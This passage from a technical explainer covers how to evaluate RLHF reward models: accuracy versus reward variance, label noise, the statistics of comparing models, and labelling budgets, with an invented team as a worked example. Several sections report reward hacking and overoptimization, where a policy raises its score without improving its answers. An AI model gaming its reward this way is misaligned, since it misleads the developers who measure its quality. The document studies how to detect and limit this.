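A made-up case shows how little such a failure can lower accuracy. Suppose a reward model orders all ordinary answers perfectly but gives its highest score to a type of worthless answer that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. Only about 0.2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one of these answers, so the model is 99.8 percent accurate. With best-of-16, the user gets a worthless answer 1.6 percent of the time. With best-of-1,280, the number Wen and colleagues used, that rises to 72 percent. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to write worthless answers almost every time.

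In this example, the average error is tiny, but the damage has no useful limit because optimization concentrates on the error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, makes the general point that good predictions on one set of answers don't guarantee good behaviour after optimization has changed which answers the policy writes. A developer can't use this point to estimate how likely a given reward model is to fail, because it only describes what can happen.

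In a small experiment, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models by how UltraRM-13b, used as the gold reward, scores the answers they lead to. The policy is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A standard Bradley-Terry model and two alternatives gave similar results with best-of-n, but under PPO the two alternatives soon led to worse policies. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to raise its score without improving its answers.

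Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust to optimization, even when they reached that loss through different combinations of model size and amount of data. But those models all used the same architecture and learned from the same gold reward, whereas developers often choose between reward models with different designs and training data. The comparison also matched models on loss, which, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the margins.

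Another question is how much optimization a reward model's training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the choice of an answer as picking from many candidates whose qualities follow a bell curve. They prove that the average improvement in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The improvement is limited either by how far the policy can move or by how much the comparisons reveal, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy drift further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization.

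More data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the data's part of the limit by only 24 percent. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. Real reward models learn patterns that apply to many answers, so a developer shouldn't use the proof to calculate an exact stopping point. But a curve of the same form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons.

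KL divergence isn't a good way to compare optimization methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement. When they compared the methods at equal reward model scores, the two looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward.

### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also fail to improve a policy even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, one good, one fair and one poor. Reward model X orders all three correctly but gives them nearly the same score. Reward model Y scores the poor answer above the fair one, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong.

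| | Good answer | Fair answer | Poor answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Starting probability (%) | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.500 |
| Score from X | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | |
| Probability after one step with X (%) | 30.3 | 40.0 | 29.7 | 0.503 |
| Score from Y | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | |
| Probability after one step with Y (%) | 43.8 | 30.4 | 25.8 | 0.590 |

Each step raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below the policy's average score. The good answer scores only 0.01 above the average with X but 0.46 above it with Y. Quality therefore improves 30 times as much with Y, even though Y is less accurate. X would still lead the policy to the good answer with enough steps, and X would be the better choice for best-of-n.

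This small step raises true quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and score, which is

correlation between quality and score × σq × standard deviation of the score

If the errors are normally distributed, accuracy determines the correlation but not the last term. The square of that term is the reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers a particular policy tends to write.

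Multiplying all of X's scores by 50 wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. X's scores might already span a normal range overall, with most of that range taken up by answers this policy almost never writes, such as gibberish. The training signal also comes from a limited sample of answers, so it contains random noise, which the multiplication would increase too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of rescaling didn't change the results in preliminary experiments.

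Their main theorem sets a minimum on the time that policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, needs to improve a policy by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power of −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum time rises tenfold. The theorem holds at any level of accuracy, whether improvement means a higher score or higher true quality.

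Two further theorems follow from this. The first is that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can improve it quickly if it scores one excellent answer far above the rest. The second is that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because the same scores can vary widely across one policy's answers and little across another's. Both proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each answer. Real language models share parameters across answers, so Razin and colleagues also tested the idea in practice.

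They used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs of the policy's own answers and pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, all labelled by ArmoRM. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, and they put all the models on a common scale before comparing them.

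| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own answers for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| For 75 percent of prompts | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| For 50 percent | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| For 25 percent | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| For none | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
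| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training with the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the less accurate models even worked better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined what counted as a good answer. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

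The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which matters more. The best evidence that variance itself matters is the squeezed version of ArmoRM, which differs from the original only in how far apart its scores are.

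Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With less accurate reward models, the gold reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate ones typically reached a given gold reward with less drift from the starting policy. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long a developer can train.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest reward variance for every policy, and its reward rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate for this to produce the highest gold reward.

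In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, reward models did badly when they started from a different model than the policy did. The same dependence on the policy may be part of the reason. However, low variance mainly explains slow improvement, and a mismatched reward model could also make more errors on the policy's answers.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that with a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The paper uses this result to choose training prompts whose answers receive varied scores. But the guaranteed improvement is in the reward used for training, so if the reward model gives high scores to bad answers, the policy's answers may not improve.

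### Noisy training labels

A reward model's margins can shrink while its accuracy stays almost the same. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. They report that performance was unaffected until they had swapped 30 to 40 percent of the pairs. As they swapped more pairs, the probability that the models gave to the chosen answer moved towards 50 percent.

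Randomly swapping some of the labels should shrink the margin between two answers' rewards without changing which answer ranks higher. If people would choose the better answer 90 percent of the time, swapping 30 percent of the labels lowers that share to 66 percent in the training data. A reward model that learns this probability will still rank the pair correctly, but the margin between the two rewards falls from 2.2 to 0.66.

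The detailed results of Shen and colleagues are less reassuring than their summary, because they show that a high tolerance for noise is common but not guaranteed. With 30 percent of the labels swapped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. A model whose best accuracy was 70 percent would then score between about 55 percent, which is close to guessing, and 66.5 percent. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's data had the largest drop.

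Lower confidence is sometimes an improvement. On UltraFeedback, swapping 30 percent of the labels reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the noise partly corrected this.

Shen and colleagues did not use their reward models to train policies. Noisy training labels would lower reward variance if the margins on the policy's answers also shrank. If those margins all shrank by the same factor, a developer could undo this by rescaling the scores. The greater danger is that the differences between answers become small compared with the model's random errors, which rescaling can't fix.

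### Are moderately accurate reward models better?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. Separate reward models judged whether the answers were relevant, factually correct and complete. For each criterion, the best-performing policy had trained with a reward model that was not the most accurate.

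| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in training (%) | Accuracy of the reward model that judged the result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49 to 69 | 69.6 |
| Factual correctness | 64 to 77 | 77.8 |
| Completeness | 44 to 70 | 70.9 |

The evidence for a general rule is weak. All the results come from one dataset, and the judges were wrong on between a fifth and a third of their test examples. The reward models' accuracy also varied with how long they had trained, so another effect of longer training, such as overfitting, could be responsible. One of the moderately accurate reward models could also come first by chance, since each task has many of them and only one most accurate model. If ten reward models were equally useful and the measurements were noisy, the most accurate would come first only one time in ten.

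Chen and colleagues suggest that the best reward models gave more varied rewards, which encouraged policies to explore. The rewards did vary more for relevance and completeness, but less for factual correctness. Their figures describe rewards over the course of training, whereas Razin and colleagues measured how much scores varied among answers to the same prompt, so the two findings can't be compared directly.

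Razin and colleagues' theory implies that there are good and bad reward models at almost every level of accuracy, so it doesn't favour moderate accuracy. If two reward models spread their scores equally widely over the policy's answers, the theory gives no reason to choose the less accurate one.

### Predicting the effect of a reward model before training

If covariance determines the direction and speed of early training, a developer should be able to measure it in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* by making controlled changes to a reward model.

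1. They trained eight altered versions of a reward model. The researchers designed each one to give more or less credit for headings and bold text, for list markers and for closing summaries, and half of them to give more credit for lists of outside resources as well. A ninth version, the control, kept the original preferences.
2. They took six partly trained policies with 1.7 billion parameters and sampled 16 answers from each to each of 200 prompts.
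3. They scored these answers with the control and the altered versions, then calculated how the change in score varied with each feature of the answers and with gold reward. The gold reward was the average of two stronger reward models.
4. After recording their predictions, they trained every policy with every version for 200 steps, which made 54 training runs.

In two of the eight versions, many answers grew to the maximum length, so Wang and colleagues left these versions out of the main analysis, following a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, they predicted changes in the four features of the answers. In 20 cases they predicted the same direction of change for all six policies, and that direction was right in all 20. For headings and bold text, list markers, and length, the covariances explained 82 percent of the change after 200 steps.

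Quality was harder to predict. Over the first 30 steps, the covariances predicted how the changes to the reward model would rank by their effect on gold reward, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89, but by step 200 the order of the altered versions had reversed. Wang and colleagues also tested three realistic upgrades to the reward model, which kept their order.

Their follow-up analyses link the reversal to how much the policies had changed. When they measured the covariance again partway through training, some incentives had grown and others had changed direction. The policy no longer wrote the same mix of answers as in the original measurement, so a developer planning a long training run would need to repeat the measurement on fresh answers during training.

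## Comparing two reward models and designing a better test

Suppose a team has to choose between two reward models (the team and its results are invented). The current model scores 94 percent on a curated benchmark of 500 pairs and 71 percent on 2,000 natural pairs that the team kept out of training. A new model scores 92 and 73 percent, respectively, on the same two sets. Each natural pair has a label from one person. A second person also judged 400 of these pairs and agreed with the first label 70 percent of the time.

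The two tests favour different models, so the team should start by checking whether either lead could be due to chance.

### Whether a difference is real

If a model's long-run accuracy on a kind of pair is p, its score on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The margins below are 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95 percent interval.

| Test | Pairs or prompts | Score (%) | Margin (points) |
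|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 86.5 | ± 11.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3 | ± 7.3 |
| The team's curated benchmark | 500 | 94 | ± 2.1 |
| The team's natural pairs | 2,000 | 71 | ± 2.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 9,000 | 73.2 | ± 0.9 |

On MT-Bench Hard, a score of 86.5 percent means 32 right answers out of 37. The Wilson interval, a method better suited to small samples, gives a range of 72 to 94 percent for the long-run accuracy, so this subset can distinguish two models only if their accuracies are very different.

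Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing their separate scores, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference. In the team's natural pairs, only the new model matches the label on 200, and only the current model does on 160. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 25. The new model leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Someone who saw only the two scores would need a margin of about 2.8 points, so they couldn't rule out chance.

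On the curated benchmark, only the current model is right on 30 pairs, and only the new model is right on 20. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the current model's lead is weak evidence that it is better.

Picking the best of many models takes more data. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, calculate how many models a test can compare with less than a 5 percent risk of picking the wrong winner. A test with 1,500 labels, 75 percent of them correct, can compare at least 17 models if the best is 10 points ahead and the others are 75 percent accurate. Leading reward models are usually separated by much less than 10 points.

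### How label noise changes a difference

If every label has the same chance e of being wrong, and the models' errors are independent of the label errors, noise keeps the expected order of two models but brings their scores closer together:

observed lead = true lead × (1 − 2e)

The formula follows from the pairs on which only one model is right. The test scores that model as correct when the label is right, and the other model as correct when the label is wrong. With e = 0.245, the estimate for Anthropic's data, a true lead of 4 points becomes an observed lead of about 2. The team's 70 percent agreement gives an e of about 0.184, so its observed lead of 2 points corresponds to a true lead of about 3.2.

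Label noise shrinks the measured difference between the two models but doesn't change how often they disagree, so the random error in that difference stays about the same. A paired comparison therefore needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. This factor equals 1/(2A − 1), where A is the agreement rate, so the comparison needs about 3.8 times as many pairs at 63 percent agreement and 2.5 times as many at 70 percent.

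Label noise can reverse the ranking of two reward models if the labels are wrong more often on the pairs that only the better model gets right. Suppose only model A is right on 12 percent of pairs and only model B is right on 8 percent, so A's true lead is 4 points. Suppose also that B has learned to score long answers higher and many labellers prefer them too, so the wrong labels tend to agree with B.

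| | Labels right where only A is right (%) | Labels right where only B is right (%) | A's observed lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread noise | 70 | 70 | +1.6 |
| Labellers share B's taste for length | 65 | 80 | −1.2 |

In the second row, collecting more pairs would only make the team more confident that B is better. Dorner and Hardt show that taking a majority vote of several labels per pair can restore the right order in cases like this. With these numbers, though, A moves ahead only with nine labels per pair, and by just 0.2 points. If more than half of labellers pick the longer answer even when it is worse, a majority vote adds to the problem. The team could instead recalculate B's lead using only pairs whose answers are similar in length. If the lead disappears, length is the likely cause.

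### What 71 percent means for the team

At 70 percent agreement, the accuracy ceiling is between 70 and 82 percent, and the bell-curve estimate is 78. The current model is therefore probably 7 to 11 points below that ceiling, though someone looking at its curated score might think the model's own errors had lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points.

Correcting for noise that is equal on every pair gives

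(0.71 − 0.184) / (1 − 2 × 0.184) = 0.83

The bell-curve assumptions give 79 percent. The agreement rate comes from only 400 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which alone could move the 83 percent figure anywhere from 80 to 88. The team can reasonably say that the model picks the majority answer about four times in five.

Next, the team wants to know which pairs the models get wrong. It has a language model grade every answer, then groups the pairs by the difference in grades. The labels still come from people. If the labellers had also rated the difference in quality, a careless labeller could have affected both a pair's label and its group.

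| Quality gap | Pairs | Agreement (%) | Highest possible ceiling (%) | Current model (%) | Current model, corrected (%) | New model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 500 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Medium | 700 | 72 | 83 | 75 | 88 | 77 |
| Narrow | 800 | 56 | 67 | 56 | 67 | 60 |
| All | 2,000 | 70 | 80 | 71 | 81 | 73 |

The last row averages the ceilings and corrected scores of the three groups. This lowers the highest possible ceiling from 82 to 80 percent and the corrected accuracy from 83 to 81, because it drops the assumption that narrow pairs are as easy to label as wide ones.

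The current model has little room to improve on wide pairs. Most of the new model's advantage comes from narrow pairs, where it gets 35 more right. The corrected figure for narrow pairs is uncertain by at least 10 points, because dividing by 1 − 2e, which is only 0.34 there, also magnifies the sampling error. The new model may be slightly worse on wide pairs, but a difference of 10 pairs out of 500 is too small to tell.

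### One label per pair or several

The team now plans a larger test to confirm the new model's lead. It could label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per pair gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two models. They checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets. They mention reward modelling among the tasks this kind of comparison applies to.

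Taking the majority of three labels per pair multiplies the observed lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the chance that a single label is right. This factor is never more than 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many pairs divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73, so it always helps more.

The next table shows what the team would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true lead of 3.2 points, assuming the models disagree on 18 percent of pairs and every pair is equally noisy.

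| Labelling plan | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Majority of three labels | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| Two labels, and a third only if they differ | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Perfect labels, for comparison | 1,400 | |

The third plan saves labels by stopping when the first two people agree. Dorner and Hardt suggest that such plans could make repeated labelling more competitive, but in this case labelling each pair once still takes fewer labels in total. Assuming that every pair is equally noisy also favours repeated labelling, because a majority vote is hardly more reliable than a single label when people are evenly split on a pair.

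The result changes if the pairs are expensive. With the team's numbers, collecting three labels per pair becomes the better plan once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.9 times as much as a label. Generating two chatbot answers to an existing prompt costs almost nothing, but a pair that an expert has to write or check could easily cost more than that. Dorner and Hardt make two other exceptions, for testers who care more about a model's exact accuracy than about which model is better, and for label errors that favour the worse model.

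Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy through simulations. The simulations were based on five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations, and varied the number of items and labels per item. In four of the five sets, the smallest labeling budget that separated two models on accuracy used only one or two labels per item.

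Measures of the full range of opinion needed many more labels per item. One of them, total variation, compares the share of people who gave each response with the shares a model predicts. It did best with 40 to 240 labels per item, but it could need fewer labels in total than accuracy did. On the toxic comments, it separated the models with 1,000 labels, while accuracy needed 2,500.

This explains some advice that seems to contradict *Don't Label Twice*. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research article about the simulations, says that one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten may be necessary. But like *Don't Label Twice*, it recommends more items over more raters when the goal is to match the majority vote. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* finds that even five to ten responses per item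 are too few for many common measures.

The exact numbers may not apply to reward models, because the two simulated models gave several varying responses to each item, while a reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time. Pandita and colleagues also hadn't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

The team could therefore label 3,500 pairs once and give another 200 pairs ten labels each. The first set would show which model is more accurate. The second would give a better estimate of the ceiling and show whether the models' margins match how divided people are. If a model's margin implies that 90 percent of people prefer an answer but only 60 percent do, the model is overconfident. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels on a small sample before the main test, to find unclear instructions while they are still easy to change.

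### Whose answers to test

Since the reward model will score the policy's answers, it seems natural to test it on those. Wen and colleagues checked this in their experiment with swapped labels. They measured accuracy on answers from four language models, including the policy, and calculated how well each accuracy predicted the outcome.

| Source of the test answers | Spearman correlation, best-of-n | Spearman correlation, PPO |
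|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, the policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own answers gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-n. Most of the differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty, which is about 0.04 on each of the first four rows. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy may not be necessary.

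That conclusion may not hold for reward models with different training data. The reward models in this experiment differed only in their share of swapped labels, so none was likely to judge other chatbots' answers well but the policy's badly. The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback answers had that weakness. The team should test mostly on the policy's answers, which also let it measure reward variance. Some answers from stronger models would be useful too, because PPO may move the policy towards answers it rarely writes now.

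The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and made test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the chosen answer came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it was most informative when the chosen answer came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so a reward model has to distinguish very good answers from fairly good ones.

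The test prompts should also resemble the ones in use, especially for PPO. When GPT-4o reworded some of the test prompts, accuracy still predicted best-of-n results almost as well, but its Spearman correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose.

### Two answers per prompt or more

Wen and colleagues also compared tests with two answers per prompt to tests with five. With five, the correlation between accuracy and the outcome rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Other ways of comparing the reward model's ranking of the five answers with the gold ranking did about as well. Calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, was much less useful, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

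A test with five answers per prompt contains more text and more comparisons, so Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two kinds of limit.

- Fixed number of answers: Using more answers per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test grew.
- Fixed number of human comparisons: More answers per prompt helped for best-of-n, though with a small budget the benefit soon faded as the number rose. For PPO there was no significant advantage.

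The second limit is more realistic for a team that pays people to compare answers. In the experiment, simulated labellers made noisy choices, and a sorting procedure turned them into a ranking. Ranking five answers this way takes about seven comparisons, which the team could instead use to label one pair of answers for each of seven prompts.

Adding answers takes less work when a program can check them. On PPE's correctness data, Frick and colleagues compared pairwise accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which uses all 32 answers to each prompt and is roughly the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. The area under the curve predicted the results of DPO training better on all five sets of questions, although the comparison again used only nine reward models.

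Several pairs from one prompt aren't independent evidence, because a reward model that misunderstands the prompt may get them all wrong. If results on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, five pairs carry about as much information as 2.8 independent ones. The team should calculate margins of error by resampling whole prompts, because resampling individual pairs would make the margins too narrow.

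### Ties

The team's labellers also declared ties on another 500 pairs, which the scores above leave out. The team has three ways to handle them.

Dropping the ties, as PPE does, keeps accuracy simple but hides how a model behaves when neither answer is better.

The team could also keep the ties and give each model half a point for every tie. The current model would then score 66.8 percent and the new one 68.4. The order would stay the same, but the lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, and the test would provide no new information about either model. Forcing labellers to choose a winner would be worse, because it would add random noise.

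Scoring the ties separately is more informative, particularly before PPO. A reward model should give tied answers similar scores, and the team can check whether the model's margins are smaller on tied pairs than on pairs with a clear winner. Malik and colleagues include this check in RewardBench 2 because, if the scores of equally good answers differ too much, training may push the policy towards one of them and reduce the variety of its answers more than it improves their correctness.

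Pairs on which people strongly disagree need their own group. Averaging the labels makes such a pair look like a tie, but either answer would please some users and annoy others.

### The average or the weakest domain

Frick and colleagues got their correlation of 0.80 between accuracy and DPO training results by judging reward models mainly on their weaker categories. They used six categories of human votes, including programming, mathematics, and easy and hard prompts, and put the scores on a common scale so that a hard category wouldn't always count as the weakest. They then summarized each reward model by a low, middle or high point in its range of category scores. The low points gave the best predictions for nearly every measure.

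The evidence for the low point is weak, because with nine reward models, an improvement from the main figure of 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to trust.

The lowest of several scores is also usually low partly by chance. If the team's 2,000 pairs were divided equally among six domains, and the current model were equally good in all of them, its lowest score would still be about 3 points below its average. The gap tends to be larger when some domains are very small.

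The team would do better to report each model's accuracy in every domain, with its margin of error. It could then choose the model with the best average among those that meet a minimum standard in the domains where failure would be serious, such as medical questions. If a model falls just short in one of these domains, the team should test it on more pairs from that domain before rejecting it.

### What the team should run next

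Before using either model for best-of-n, the team can test the actual choice it will make.

1. Sample 16 answers from the policy to each of several hundred new user prompts, or however many answers the finished system will use.
2. Have both reward models pick an answer.
3. Where the picks differ, have people compare them without knowing which model chose which. With 400 such prompts, a split of more than about 55 to 45 is unlikely to be chance.
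4. Compare some of the new model's picks with randomly chosen answers, to check that best-of-n is worth its cost at all.
5. On questions with checkable answers, plot how often the pick is correct as the number of answers rises from 1 to 32.

The last step can reveal overoptimization. Frick and colleagues found that on MBPP-Plus, the programming test, many reward models picked worse answers as they were given more to choose from. A team that saw this could give the reward model fewer answers or change the model.

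The new model is the better candidate for best-of-n because its lead comes mostly from narrow pairs, and the policy's 16 answers to a prompt will often be close in quality. If the human comparisons don't favour the new model, the team should keep the current one, whatever the pairwise scores are.

PPO needs further checks because the policy changes as it learns from the scores. The team should first check that the reward model started from the same model as the policy and was trained on similar prompts, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can ruin the result. It should then measure the reward variance and the accuracy on pairs of very good and fairly good answers from the policy.

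The team should also read the highest-scoring answers. If one answer in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model scores very highly, the team would need to read about 3,000 random answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. It should appear quickly among the top-scoring answers from a large sample.

The team can then train a policy briefly with each reward model, using the same settings, and save several versions along the way. People should compare these versions with the starting policy, because a reward model's scores can't be used to find its own mistakes. The team should also label a few hundred pairs of answers from a late version. If the reward model's accuracy on these pairs is well below its accuracy on the starting policy's answers, or people have stopped preferring the newer versions, a longer run is likely to do harm.

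### What to publish with an accuracy score

- The number of prompts and pairs in each part of the test, with margins of error calculated by prompt.
- Who or what produced the labels, how many labels each pair has, and how often independent labellers agreed on a stated sample.
- Which language models wrote the answers, and how the testers chose the pairs.
- The share of ties and how the score treats them.
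- Accuracy by domain and by quality gap, and the weights behind any average.
- For a comparison of two models, the number of pairs that each model alone got right.
- The result of a search for the test prompts in the training data.
- The reward model's score for every answer, so that others can calculate margins and make paired comparisons with new models.
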